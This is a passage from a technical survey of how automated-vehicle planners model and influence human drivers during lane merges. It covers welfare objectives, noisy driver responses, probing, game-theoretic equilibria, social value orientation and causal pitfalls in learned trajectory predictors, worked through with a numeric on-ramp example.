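A planner that improves its plan in small steps needs the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as the plan changes. For the welfare design, $R_V$ becomes the sum of everyone's utilities. Assume for now that H pursues H's own welfare without mistakes, so that $r_H$ is the same as $u_H$, and let $\tau$ be a single number, such as how close to H the vehicle enters the lane. Changing it affects each person directly, and also through H's response:

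$$\frac{dW}{d\tau} = \sum_i \frac{\partial u_i}{\partial \tau} + \left(\sum_i \frac{\partial u_i}{\partial h}\right)\frac{dh^*}{d\tau}$$

At the best response, a tiny change in $h$ makes H neither better nor worse off. If it made H better off, H would already have made it. So $\partial u_H / \partial h$ is zero, and only the vehicle $V$ and driver F remain in the second term:

$$\frac{dW}{d\tau} = \sum_i \frac{\partial u_i}{\partial \tau} + \left(\frac{\partial u_V}{\partial h} + \frac{\partial u_F}{\partial h}\right)\frac{dh^*}{d\tau}$$

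Economists call this the envelope theorem. H still loses from the merge through the direct term $\partial u_H / \partial \tau$, but H's own adjustment has no further effect on H. Influence therefore changes the total only through its effects on the vehicle and third parties.

Suppose that the merge takes $g$ metres out of the gap H likes to keep, and H drops back by $h$ metres. H loses $(g-h)^2$ person-seconds for the gap still missing and $h^2$ for the braking, so H loses least by dropping back $g/2$ metres. When $g$ is 2 metres, H drops back 1 metre and loses 2 person-seconds. F loses 1 person-second for each metre that H drops back. These figures match the ramp table.

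If the vehicle now takes another 10 centimetres, H's loss rises from 2 to 2.205. Without any adjustment it would have risen to 2.210, so adjusting reduces H's loss by just 0.005 person-seconds. The same adjustment increases F's loss by 0.05, ten times as much. A selfish planner with this driver model would include neither figure, because its gradient contains only the terms for $u_V$.

The planner still needs $dh^*/d\tau$, the rate at which H's response changes with the plan. Since $\partial u_H / \partial h = 0$ at the best response to every plan, differentiating that equation with respect to $\tau$ gives

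$$\frac{dh^*}{d\tau} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 u_H}{\partial h^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 u_H}{\partial h\,\partial \tau}$$

This is implicit differentiation, and Sadigh applies it in the same way to the learned reward $r_H$. In the example, $g$ takes the place of $τ$ and the two second derivatives are −4 and 2, so H drops back an extra half metre for each metre the vehicle takes. When a plan contains many steering and speed commands, the derivatives become matrices but the formula stays the same.

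The envelope result fails when H maximises something other than H's own welfare. For example, a habitual tailgater might drop back only half a metre when 1 metre would be best for them. At half a metre, $\partial u_H / \partial h$ is 2 person-seconds per metre, so a plan that pushes this driver slightly further back raises their welfare, and the welfare sum should count that gain. A driver who cares about others' rewards may instead give up more room than is best for them.

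The formula can also be wrong when H's options are limited, because Sadigh's derivation assumes that the driver's reward is smooth and that nothing restricts the driver's choice. If F is so close that H can drop back only 0.8 metres, H stays at 0.8 whatever the vehicle does, so the true rate of change is zero, but the formula would still give one half.

H's best response can also jump. At some plans H is indifferent between yielding and refusing, and a slight change in the plan changes H's choice. H loses nothing by switching, but in the ramp case the switch raises the utility of the vehicle's passenger from −8 to +6. The gradient does not exist at the jump, and gradients on either side don't reveal it. A planner that follows gradients from a plan H would refuse may therefore never find the better plan, where H yields. It should run one search from a plan H would refuse and another from a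 plan H would yield to.

### Drivers who make mistakes

An exact best response makes the ramp case too easy. Yielding costs H 2 person-seconds and refusing costs 3, so H always yields and the vehicle should always move in. Real drivers are less dependable. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, treat the driver's actions as only "(noisily) optimal". If H picks each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta u_H}$, as in the model of mistakes already introduced, the probability of yielding is

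$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,\Delta}}$$

where $\Delta$ is H's utility from yielding minus H's utility from refusing. In the ramp case $\Delta = -2 - (-3) = 1$. A higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes.

| $\beta$ | $p$ | Expected total from moving in | Welfare planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (coin toss) | 0.50 | −4.5 | waits |
| 1 | 0.73 | −1.0 | waits |
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 0 | is indifferent |
| 2 | 0.88 | +1.2 | moves in |
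| infinite (best response) | 1 | +3 | moves in |

A selfish planner moves in once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.29, because its threshold for $p$ is 0.57.

The vehicle can change $p$ by changing $\Delta$. Suppose that $\beta$ is 1 and the vehicle enters with a longer lead, so that H loses only 1 person-second by yielding. Then $\Delta$ is 2, $p$ rises to 0.88, and the expected total from moving in becomes +2.1. The vehicle could also enter so close to H that H loses 5 by refusing instead of 3. Then $\Delta$ is 3, $p$ is 0.95, and the expected total is +2.2. With these numbers, the close entry scores slightly higher than the longer lead, even though it works by threatening H with a larger loss and the objective counts H's welfare equally.

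These figures leave out fright and the risk of a crash. If the closer entry frightens H by more than about a tenth of a person-second, the longer lead is better. An extra one-in-a-billion risk of death from the closer entry would be more than enough to make the longer lead better, since it is equivalent to about 2.3 person-seconds at the official rate. If a designer omits these terms, or too readily assumes that people yield under pressure, the planner will force other drivers to yield in order to raise total welfare.

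The expected loss from a wrong model of H can be calculated. If the planner assumes that $p$ is 1 when it is really 0.7, the vehicle moves in and the three people lose an average of 1.5 person-seconds compared with waiting. If it assumes that $p$ is 0 when it is really 0.9, the vehicle waits and forgoes an average gain of 1.5 person-seconds. The two losses are equal only because 0.7 and 0.9 are equally far from the threshold of 0.8. At the extremes, moving in on a driver who never yields loses 12 person-seconds, while waiting for one who always yields forgoes 3.

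Some prediction errors do not affect welfare because they leave the planner's decision unchanged. A planner that assumes $p$ is 1 when it is 0.85 still correctly moves in. For this decision, a driver model that is slightly wrong when $p$ is around 0.8 can reduce welfare more than one that is badly wrong about drivers who nearly always yield. Average accuracy across all drivers is therefore a poor guide to how much a model will raise or lower welfare.

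A planner's errors are also easier to detect when it overestimates how likely people are to yield, because it has to abort merges and its designers can count them. When it underestimates this, it waits, so no one learns whether H would have let the vehicle in.

### Probing

To find out whether driver H will let it merge, a vehicle can move a little way towards the lane and watch what H does. *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2019) points out that when there is no gap, the vehicle has to be proactive in telling willing drivers from unwilling ones. A probe is an action the vehicle takes partly to learn about another driver.

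Suppose that 70% of drivers in H's position always yield and 30% never do. Without further information $p$ is 0.7, so the vehicle waits and the total is 0. If it could identify H's type for certain, it would merge ahead of the 70% and gain an average of 2.1 person-seconds. A realistic probe gives weaker evidence. Say that 80% of the yielding drivers slow down when the vehicle edges over, and so do 10% of the others. If H slows, Bayes' rule raises $p$ from 0.7 to

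$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.8}{0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.1} \approx 0.95$$

and the vehicle merges. If H does not slow, $p$ falls to 0.34 and the vehicle waits. On average this gains about 1.3 person-seconds, so the probe is worthwhile if it costs everyone together less than that.

The calculation works because H's willingness to yield is a lasting trait that shows in H's first reaction. If every driver decided at the last moment, and yielded 70% of the time, edging over would reveal nothing about what H will do. Probing can reduce uncertainty about what kind of driver H is, but not the randomness that $\beta$ describes.

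Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, tested probing with eight drivers in a simulator. Each drove attentively in some runs and played a game on a phone in others. The automated car probed by nudging into the driver's lane, braking in front of the driver, or inching into an intersection. It estimated the driver's attentiveness more accurately than a car that only watched. Averaged over both kinds of car, the estimated probability that the driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones, so many individual estimates must have remained doubtful. With distracted drivers, the probing car responded to its estimates by returning to its own lane, braking less sharply or backing out of the intersection.

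A planner that only observes a driver can systematically underestimate the driver's desired speed, because a driver stuck behind a slower car looks like one who is content to go slowly. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023) simulated a driver who wanted to travel at 25 metres per second but was following an automated car that started at 20. After 50 seconds, passive observation gave an estimate of 19.86 metres per second for the driver's desired speed. Alternating five seconds of observation with five of probing raised the estimate to 23.56.

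In Sadigh and colleagues' design, the vehicle receives a separate reward for reducing its uncertainty. The designers set the weight of this reward against the vehicle's ordinary goals by trial and error. The reward can lead the vehicle to gather information that nobody needs. For instance, the car that brakes in front of a driver to test their attention has no merge to make. A welfare planner that looks far enough ahead doesn't need the extra reward, because its welfare estimates already include the better merges that information makes possible, as in the calculation above. Zhu and colleagues build a planner that works this way, though with a selfish objective. It plans over a tree of possible reactions and updates its estimate of each driver along every branch. In one simulated roundabout, the vehicle edges towards the outer lane, exits if the other driver yields, and otherwise goes round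 again.

Probing can also help the driver being probed. In one of Sadigh's simulations, the automated car is alongside a driver who may want to move into its lane. The car slows and shifts away to find out. A driver who wants to merge then starts to move across, and completes the merge sooner than if the car had only watched. This happens even though the car's reward doesn't include any benefit to the driver.

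Most probes are less welcome, and they carry risks. Sadigh reports that some of the experiments brought the automated car dangerously close to the human's car or made the two collide. Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu (2026), in *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*, address this kind of danger with a planner that considers a probe only if the average cost of its worst simulated outcomes stays below a set limit. Sadigh (2020), in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes a simpler safeguard, in which the car gives up the merge if it senses that the driver is distracted.

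It is less clear how people feel about being probed. Sadigh and colleagues did not test this, and they note that a defensive driver might become more aggressive in response. A welfare planner needs to estimate both how drivers feel about the probe and how it changes their driving. In the worked example, the probe does more harm than good if edging over causes H and F annoyance or alarm equivalent to more than 1.3 person-seconds in total. If it also makes H less likely to yield, the probe makes the merge harder.

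## Joint plans and games with drivers who care about others

The driver models so far assume that H is self-interested. But real drivers often slow down to let a stranger in, even though it delays them and gains them nothing. A planner can allow for this by planning both cars' moves together, as if the drivers were a team, or by modeling each driver as having some concern for the other and predicting how they will settle who goes first.

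### Choosing both cars' actions together

Bansal and colleagues treat the drivers as a team. Their planner searches over the actions of both cars and picks the pair of plans with the highest joint reward, using the selfishness factor $\alpha$ already described:

$$(\tau^*, h^*) = \arg\max_{\tau,\,h}\; \alpha R_R(\tau,h) + (1-\alpha) R_H(\tau,h)$$

The vehicle drives the first step of $\tau^*$. A person controls the other car, so the planner can only use $h^*$ to forecast what that person will do.

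Each car has five possible actions: speed up, slow down, hold its speed, steer left or steer right. Two cars therefore have 25 combinations per step. Looking 6 seconds ahead in steps of 0.2 seconds would give about $10^{42}$ sequences, so the planner uses one-second steps, which reduces the number to $25^6$, or about 244 million. To avoid examining them all, it adds the reward each partial sequence has earned so far to the most reward possible in the remaining seconds, and extends the sequence with the highest total first. It drops any partial sequence whose total is lower than the score of a complete plan it has already found. The search usually finishes within 0.2 seconds.

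To test the planner, Bansal and colleagues recruited 21 people and kept the 19 who had driving licences. Each participant saw the road from above and used a keyboard to drive a car that had to swap lanes with the automated car before the road ended, after 100 or 200 metres. The researchers did not tell participants that the other car was automated. They recorded 325 trials across both road lengths and six values of $\alpha$, and counted how often each car failed to reach its lane in time.

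| $\alpha$ | Human fails | Vehicle fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 (fully altruistic) | 15.2% | 52.2% |
| 0.2 | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| 0.4 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.6 | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| 0.8 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1.0 (selfish) | 8.3% | 6.7% |

Both cars did best at 0.6, and human drivers merged significantly faster at 0.6 than at 1.0. But the differences in failures are small in absolute terms. The vehicle's percentages are consistent with one failure in 47 trials at 0.6 and four in 60 at 1.0, a gap that chance could easily produce. The study didn't test 0.5, which weights the two people equally.

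The failure of full altruism is too large to be chance. At $\alpha = 0$ the planner gets no reward for moving its own car into the right lane. Once the human has merged, plans that end in either lane score the same, and the planner breaks ties at random, so the vehicle wanders. Its indicator signalled a lane change, which may have misled the human drivers and made them fail more often too. Participants rated this vehicle the least considerate of the six. A utilitarian planner would not behave this way, because it also counts its own passenger's welfare.

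The advantage of $\alpha = 0.6$ over $\alpha = 1$ is harder to explain, because changing $\alpha$ changes both the vehicle's objective and its forecast of the human. At $\alpha = 1$ the planner predicts that the human will do whatever helps the vehicle most. Bansal and colleagues think this false prediction is probably why the selfish vehicle did worse even on its own objective. If so, a selfish planner with a better driver model might have matched the results at $\alpha = 0.6$. An experiment could separate the two effects by fixing the forecast and varying only the weight in the objective.

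### When the other driver is not a teammate

In the ramp case, a self-interested H and a cooperative H both yield if neither makes mistakes, since H loses 2 person-seconds by yielding and 3 by refusing. Suppose instead that H loses only 1 person-second by refusing, because H can hold a steady speed while the vehicle backs out.

| Ramp case, cheaper refusal | Vehicle | H | F | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
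| Vehicle waits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vehicle moves in, H yields | +6 | −2 | −1 | +3 |
| Vehicle moves in, H refuses | −8 | −1 | −1 | −10 |

The best joint plan is still for the vehicle to move in and H to yield, for a total gain of 3 person-seconds. A planner that weights everyone equally and treats H as a teammate therefore moves in. If H is self-interested, H refuses to yield, and the three people lose a total of 10 person-seconds. A planner that models H as self-interested waits, for a total of 0. H's self-interest thus lowers the best achievable total from 3 to 0, and wrongly assuming cooperation loses another 10 person-seconds.

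A planner that is unsure whether H will cooperate should move in only when the probability of cooperation is above 10/13, or about 0.77. Replanning can reduce the damage from a wrong guess, but only if the vehicle still has room to change its plan. In two of Bansal's trials with $\alpha$ at 0.6 and similar starting conditions, one human braked and the vehicle sped up to go first, while another accelerated and the vehicle steered across behind them.

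### Nash equilibrium and leader-follower play

Game theory does not assume that the drivers act as a team. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no driver can do better by changing only their own choice. To find the equilibria of the original ramp case, where H loses 3 by refusing, the planner also needs the outcome in which H eases off for a vehicle that waits anyway. Each cell below gives the passenger's result, then H's, with the total including F in brackets.

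| | H eases off | H holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle moves in | +6, −2 (+3) | −8, −3 (−12) |
| Vehicle waits | 0, −2 (−3) | 0, 0 (0) |

There are two equilibria. In the first, H eases off and the vehicle moves in, and each action is the best response to the other. In the second, the vehicle waits and H holds speed. The total is 3 person-seconds higher in the first, but neither driver can get from the second to the first alone.

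In leader-follower play, which economists call a Stackelberg game, one driver commits first and the other responds. The order decides the outcome. If the vehicle leads, it moves in and H eases off, but if H leads, H holds speed and the vehicle waits. On a ramp, it is often unclear who is leading. Zhang, Han and Grammatico (2025) point out in *Automated Lane Merging via Game Theory and Branch Model Predictive Control* that most leader-follower planners make the automated vehicle the leader without always explaining why. Sadigh's nested planner, for example, has the vehicle choose first.

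The problem remains even if both drivers have a welfare objective. Suppose the vehicle and H both want the highest total for all three people. When the vehicle waits and H holds speed, the total is 0. It falls to −12 if only the vehicle changes its choice and to −3 if only H does, but rises to +3 if both do. Two perfect utilitarians can therefore stay at 0 even though they agree that +3 is best, because each is unsure that the other will change too.

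Real drivers may not reason their way to an equilibrium. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) notes that people don't reason about one another to unlimited depth. One alternative, level-k reasoning, assumes that each driver thinks a fixed number of steps ahead. If a level-0 driver in the ramp case acts as if alone, the vehicle moves in and H holds speed. A level-1 driver responds to a level-0 driver, so a level-1 vehicle waits and a level-1 H eases off, which wastes 3 person-seconds. At level 2, the vehicle moves in and H holds speed again, which totals −12. The vehicle and H therefore fail to coordinate whenever they reason at the same level and succeed whenever they are one level apart.

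### Estimating concern for others from motion

Schwarting and colleagues build concern for others into the game by giving each driver a social value orientation (SVO) angle. Each driver makes the best choice for that angle, given what the other drivers do. They learn the rewards from recordings of traffic on US Highway 101.

The planner estimates each nearby driver's angle during the drive. It predicts how the driver would move at each of several angles and gives more weight to the angles whose predictions come closest to what the driver did. It then sets the vehicle's own angle and computes a Nash equilibrium, which gives the vehicle's plan.

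Schwarting and colleagues find the equilibrium by writing down the mathematical conditions that each driver's plan must meet to be the best available, and solving them all at once. Another way is to update the plans in turn, each in response to the latest versions of the others, until none of them changes, but this can take too many rounds. The solution Schwarting and colleagues find is only local, so no driver gains from a small change of plan, but a very different plan might still be better for someone.

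They tested the predictions on 92 human merges from the highway recordings. In the baseline, each driver plans alone and treats the other cars as moving obstacles that keep to their lanes. The table shows the mean squared error in predicted position, with the baseline set to 1.

| Driver model | Error |
|---|---|
| Single-agent baseline | 1.000 |
| Game between egoists | 0.947 |
| Game with the best fixed angle for each merge | 0.821 |
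| Game with continually updated angles | 0.753 |

Most of the 25% improvement comes from the angles, since the game between egoists reduces the error by only about 5%. But the angles may not measure how much the drivers care about each other. In one recorded merge, the driver in the through lane looks egoistic at 2 seconds, more prosocial by 5 seconds while dropping back, and egoistic again after the merge. A person's character is unlikely to change twice in a few seconds, so the angle may be a proxy for something the learned reward leaves out, such as the moment the driver noticed the other car.

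Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers they merged among. If there were no real difference, a result this strong would arise by chance less than 0.2% of the time. But a driver whose ramp is about to end has more to lose by waiting. If the learned reward understates that loss, the driver will look more competitive than they are.

They suggest that an automated vehicle might merge more competitively, so that it behaves as people expect. A welfare planner should predict competitive behaviour but has little reason to copy it, since a competitive driver counts other people's losses as gains. Predictability has some value, but the welfare sum already includes it because other drivers respond better to a vehicle they can predict.

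### The ramp case with different drivers

The angle can change the ramp decision completely. If H yields, H's own reward is 1 person-second higher than if H refuses, and the passenger's is 14 higher (+6 instead of −8). F loses a second either way. The advantage of yielding, as H values it, is therefore

$$\Delta = 1 \times \cos\varphi + 14 \times \sin\varphi$$

Schwarting and colleagues use the model of mistakes already introduced, with $\beta = 1$, so $p = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$.

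| H's SVO angle | $\Delta$ | $p$ | Expected total from moving in |
|---|---|---|---|
| −45° (competitive) | −9.2 | 0.0001 | −12.0 |
| 0° (egoistic) | 1.0 | 0.73 | −1.0 |
| 1.6° | 1.4 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 5° | 2.2 | 0.90 | +1.5 |
| 45° (prosocial) | 10.6 | 0.99998 | +3.0 |

A prosocial H almost always yields, while a competitive H almost never does. The competitive H refuses even though this delays H by an extra second, because it delays the passenger by 14 seconds. An angle of 1.6° is enough to justify the merge. At that angle, H weights the passenger's reward about 3% as heavily as its own, which matters only because the passenger has much more at stake.

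This assumes H knows how much the passenger stands to lose. From the next lane, H can't easily tell whether the passenger would lose 8 person-seconds or 2 if the vehicle backed out. A considerate driver who thinks the vehicle can simply wait will yield less often than the table predicts.

Schwarting and colleagues cite surveys in which about half of people are prosocial and about 40% are individualistic, or egoistic. If the remaining 10% are all competitive, the probability that a random H yields is about 0.79, just short of the 0.8 needed, so the vehicle should wait. If it could identify H's type in advance, it would merge ahead of the prosocial half and gain an average of 1.5 person-seconds. But planners tend to estimate the type late. In a simulated merge in which the other driver's true angle was 80°, the planner's estimate stayed vague until the cars began to affect each other near the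 end of the lane.

### Potential games

Finding an equilibrium gets slower as the number of cars grows. Some planners avoid this by treating the merge as a potential game, in which a single function, called the potential, rises whenever a driver makes a change that benefits them. The planner then only has to maximise the potential. The result is a Nash equilibrium, because if a driver could still gain by changing alone, the potential could still rise.

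Le and Malikopoulos (2022), in *A Cooperative Optimal Control Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, build a potential for a merge between one automated and one human-driven car. Each car $i$ has its own cost $l_i$, for accelerating and for driving below the speed limit. The cars also share a cost $l_{12}$, which rises as they get close to colliding. Car $i$ minimises $l_i\cos\varphi_i + l_{12}\sin\varphi_i$, and the planner minimises

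$$l = l_1\cos\varphi_1\sin\varphi_2 + l_2\sin\varphi_1\cos\varphi_2 + l_{12}\sin\varphi_1\sin\varphi_2$$

This works because, when car 2's plan is fixed, the middle term is constant and dividing the other two by $\sin\varphi_2$ leaves the cost that car 1 minimises. The same argument works for car 2.

Here the angle weights a shared interest in not crashing, rather than the other driver's reward as in Schwarting's formula. A driver at 90° will give up any amount of their own reward to avoid a collision but doesn't mind delaying the other car.

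Le and Malikopoulos set the vehicle's angle to 90° minus the human's, so that the vehicle gives way to an egoistic driver and goes ahead of an altruistic one. A prompt in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) sets the same target for an AI driver at an intersection, on the grounds that two accommodating drivers stall and two aggressive ones risk a collision. Choosing opposite roles does solve the problem of who goes first, but it has an odd effect on welfare. With this rule the potential becomes

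$$l = l_1\cos^2\varphi_1 + l_2\sin^2\varphi_1 + l_{12}\sin\varphi_1\cos\varphi_1$$

If the human's angle is 20°, the vehicle's is 70°, and the human's own cost gets about 7.5 times the weight of the vehicle's. The more selfish the human is, the more relative weight the planner gives to that person's own cost. The two cars' own costs get equal weight only when the human's angle is 45°.

In general, maximising a potential is not the same as maximising welfare. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic*, define each vehicle's utility as a term of its own plus a term for each pair it forms with another vehicle. Their potential, which they call the system utility, counts each pair's term once:

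$$S = \sum_i r_i + \sum_{i<j} r_{ij}$$

The sum of the vehicles' utilities counts each pair's term twice, once for each vehicle, so the potential gives interactions between vehicles half the weight that a welfare sum does.

A potential can also leave people out, because it only has to track how each driver's own choices affect that driver. In the ramp case, F has no choice to make, so a planner could omit F's lost second from the potential and still find an equilibrium between the vehicle and H.

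Fang and colleagues then weight each vehicle by its Shapley value, which is the amount it adds to the system's utility, averaged over the groups it could join. This gives vehicles in the middle of a conflict more weight than those leaving it. Their method also updates its estimate of each human driver's preferences by comparing the driver's actions with the model's predictions. In simulations of intersections without signals, these two steps made successful crossings more common. Fang and colleagues also tested the method with real vehicles. Giving more weight to the vehicles most likely to cause a deadlock may well prevent deadlocks, but it means people no longer count equally.

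Potential games are attractive partly because they are fast to solve. *PDO-Split* (2026) presents a solver for games that are close to potential games and tests it on a merge with six vehicles. Each vehicle gets a small reward for staying ahead of the others, so the game is not an exact potential game. Each pass of the solver multiplies the error by a factor that depends on how far the game is from a potential game. That factor averaged about 4 × 10⁻⁸ over random starts, so a single pass is nearly enough. The factor is this small partly because the reward for staying ahead is small, and it could be larger with real drivers who care a lot about staying ahead.

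### Which equilibrium will the other driver choose?

When there are several equilibria, the planner has to predict which one the other driver expects. Zhang and colleagues begin with a table like the one for the ramp case. The vehicle chooses a gap and whether to stay in its lane, change lanes or edge over to probe, while the cars around it either yield or drive assertively. The planner simulates each combination and calculates its costs. If it finds several Nash equilibria, it picks the one with the lowest total cost to all the vehicles. In the ramp case, the vehicle would move in on the prediction that H will ease off.

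This gives total welfare a limited role, because it is used only to choose among equilibria, outcomes in which neither side would gain by changing only its own action. In the gap case, a selfish vehicle never slows for the ramp driver, so there is no such choice to make. Letting the driver in would raise the total by 3 person-seconds, but the rule can't select that outcome because it isn't an equilibrium for a selfish vehicle.

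H may also have a different equilibrium in mind. Zhang and colleagues therefore plan a first movement that suits more than one possibility, then a separate branch for each. They compared this planner with five others on 100 recorded on-ramp merges and report the collision rates in the 2023 version of the paper. In one test, the surrounding cars replayed their recorded paths and could not react to the vehicle. In the other, they reacted according to a simple driver model.

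| Planner | Collisions, replayed traffic | Collisions, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Branches over several equilibria | 0% | 0% |
| Follows one Nash equilibrium | 0% | 0% |
| Leader-follower | 1% | 0% |
| Assumes that others always yield | 1% | 0% |
| Game solved jointly for all cars' paths | 5% | 1% |
| Potential game | 6% | 2% |

Assuming that others always yield caused no collisions when the simulated cars could react, so testing only with reactive traffic would have missed the problem. Replayed traffic has the opposite flaw, because recorded cars can't react and will hit a vehicle that any real driver would brake for. The differences at the top of the table are also tiny, since 1% is a single collision.

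*An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* does not assume that drivers are perfectly rational. Its planner starts with a probability that each driver will yield, then raises the probability of whichever action is doing better than average until the probabilities settle. The planner had no collisions in 100 simulated merges, compared with collision rates of 0%, 1% and 6% for planners based on Nash equilibrium, leader-follower play and a potential game, respectively. Those three rates are identical to those Zhang and colleagues found for the same kinds of planner on different merges, so it would be unwise to count them as independent confirmation.

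All these planners depend on the rewards their designers write down. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* warns that a small change in the weights can flip an equilibrium from yielding to aggressive merging. In the ramp case, if H would lose 2.1 person-seconds by refusing, a self-interested H who makes no mistakes yields, and moving in gains a total of 3. If H would lose only 1.9, H refuses, and moving in loses almost 11. No designer can measure a stranger's loss to within a fifth of a second. *Driving is a Game* combines game-theoretic planning with a prediction model learned from data, so it relies less on hand-written rewards.

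## Learning driver responses from data and simulation

With a learned driver model, the designer doesn't have to write H's reward by hand. The model can come from training a network on recordings of how people drove, or from letting the vehicle practise among simulated drivers until it has learned which manoeuvres work well. Recordings show real people, but those people did not choose at random when to merge. The vehicle can try any manoeuvre in a simulator, but the drivers around it are programs.

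### Querying a network once per plan

Most prediction networks take in the map and every road user's recent movements, and return a fixed forecast. An ego-conditioned network also takes in a candidate plan for the ego vehicle, the one doing the planning. Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, trained such a network for Waymo on 19 million recorded scenes. They picked one vehicle at random in each scene, gave the network the path that vehicle went on to take, and trained it to predict the paths of the others. In 5% of cases they withheld the path, so the same network also learned to forecast without it. Adding the path cut the average error by 10%.

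On the road, the planner gives the network a candidate plan in place of the recorded path. In the ramp case, it first enters the plan to move in. The network might return two futures, one where H drops back (probability 0.87) and one where H holds speed (probability 0.13). A welfare planner scores these futures +3 and −12, and the probability-weighted average is about +1. It then enters the plan to wait, which scores 0, so it chooses to move in.

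The welfare sum requires consistent predictions for H and F, because F brakes when H does. Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023), who introduced *MotionLM*, another Waymo model, point out that separate forecasts for each driver leave out such dependencies. A planner using them could pair an H who brakes hard with an F who carries on at full speed. MotionLM instead generates all the vehicles' paths together in half-second steps. At each step it picks a movement for every vehicle from a list of 169, and each choice can depend on what all the vehicles did in earlier steps. Seff and colleagues argue that half a second is short enough because drivers need at least that long to lift off the accelerator when a car ahead brakes.

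Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* that most predictors still leave out the vehicle's own motion. Their model produces a set of forecasts for everyone nearby, based on the different ways the vehicle might move.

### Seeing a merge and causing one

The 0.87 can accurately summarize the recordings and still be the wrong number for the planner. People tend to merge when they see the other driver making room, so in many recorded merges H had already begun to yield. The planner needs a prediction of what H will do if the vehicle moves in whether or not H has begun to yield.

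Suppose the recordings contain 1,000 approaches that look like the ramp case. The figures are invented.

| H before the merge | Approaches | Human driver moved in | H let them in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already easing off | 400 | 360 | 342 |
| Not easing off | 600 | 60 | 24 |
| All | 1,000 | 420 | 366 |

H yielded in 366 of the 420 merges, or 87%. Now suppose an automated vehicle moves in on all 1,000 approaches. H yields in 95% of the 400 and 40% of the 600, or 620 in total, so the correct $p$ is 0.62. Moving in therefore has an expected total of −2.7 person-seconds, whereas the network's forecast gave a gain of about 1.

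In symbols, let $z$ be whether H was already easing off. The two probabilities are

$$P(\text{yield} \mid \text{move in}) = \sum_z P(\text{yield} \mid \text{move in}, z)\, P(z \mid \text{move in})$$

$$P(\text{yield} \mid do(\text{move in})) = \sum_z P(\text{yield} \mid \text{move in}, z)\, P(z)$$

The $do$ operator marks an action that somebody imposes regardless of the circumstances. The formulas differ only in the last factor. H was easing off in 86% of the recorded merges but in only 40% of all approaches.

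A selfish planner has a threshold of 0.57, so it would move in given either figure. In this example, the error changes only the welfare planner's decision.

If the network's inputs include H's recent speeds, it can often detect that H is easing off, which reduces the problem. A vehicle that moved in only on those 400 approaches would gain an average of 0.9 person-seconds per approach across all 1,000. But the human driver may have responded to a wave or a glance that no sensor recorded. *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving* (2026) gives another example of a common cause. Traffic density affects both how close two cars are to colliding and whether a driver changes lanes, so an estimate that ignores density mixes its effect with the effect of closeness.

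Tolstaya and colleagues found this weakness in their own network. Two cars in parallel lanes slowed for the same traffic light, and the network could not distinguish this from one car reacting to the other. They suggest first checking how likely the plan is in ordinary traffic, since the network has little basis for predicting responses to an unusual plan. The check would not catch the ramp error, because people moved in on 42% of the approaches, so the plan looks ordinary.

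Conditioning on a complete plan can also give H foresight. In *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) simulate two cars heading for the same point, each 15 metres away. The human's car is travelling at 8 metres per second and the robot's at 5, so the human would normally go first, but the robot plans to accelerate hard. When both cars follow the same ordinary driving rules, the robot accelerates like that only if the human has already slowed. In a forecast conditioned on that acceleration, the human therefore always yields and the cars never collide. When the robot carries out the plan regardless, the human sometimes keeps going, and otherwise often brakes much later than forecast.

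Testing on recorded traffic favours the wrong model. Tang and colleagues argue that a network given the vehicle's whole future path will always predict the recordings better, because the path contains clues about what the other drivers did. They propose checking whether the later part of a plan changes the forecast for earlier moments, which it shouldn't, since H can't react to what the vehicle hasn't done yet. Trajectron++, an established network, failed this check on real driving data.

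Networks that build paths step by step avoid the foresight problem, because H's next movement depends only on what the vehicle has already done. In MotionLM, supplying the other vehicle's recorded path one step at a time improved accuracy by 3.7%, compared with 8.2% when the network received the whole path from the start. At least part of the larger gain comes from information that no driver would have.

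Hidden causes remain, however, and Seff and colleagues say that their method approximates the effect of an action only when there are none. In the recordings, people mostly moved over when H was making room. The network therefore raises the probability that H will yield as soon as the vehicle starts to move over, as if the vehicle's own decision were evidence that H is willing to make room.

The recordings can also distort a welfare planner's estimate of how much time H loses by yielding. If H was slowing down anyway, H would have lost some time even without the merge, but comparing recorded merges with recorded waits counts that delay as an effect of the merge. The planner may therefore overestimate both how often H yields and how much time H loses by doing so, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

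### Three recent planners

Better prediction models have been slow to improve planning. *INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) reports that on nuPlan, a simulation benchmark built from real driving logs, the strongest planners that reason about other road users still assume those users move at constant velocity. The paper attributes this to two design choices. Some designers train one network to both predict and plan, and the tasks interfere with each other. Others use forecasts only to choose from a fixed list of plans, so the forecasts never improve the plans themselves.

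BIBeR, which *Driving is a Game* presented in December 2025, starts from forecasts that do not depend on the vehicle's plan. A network supplies five possible paths for each nearby road user, and a separate program supplies 128 for the vehicle. BIBeR then takes each road user in turn and reweights that road user's paths by how well they suit the current weights of everyone else's:

$$w \leftarrow w\, e^{cR}$$

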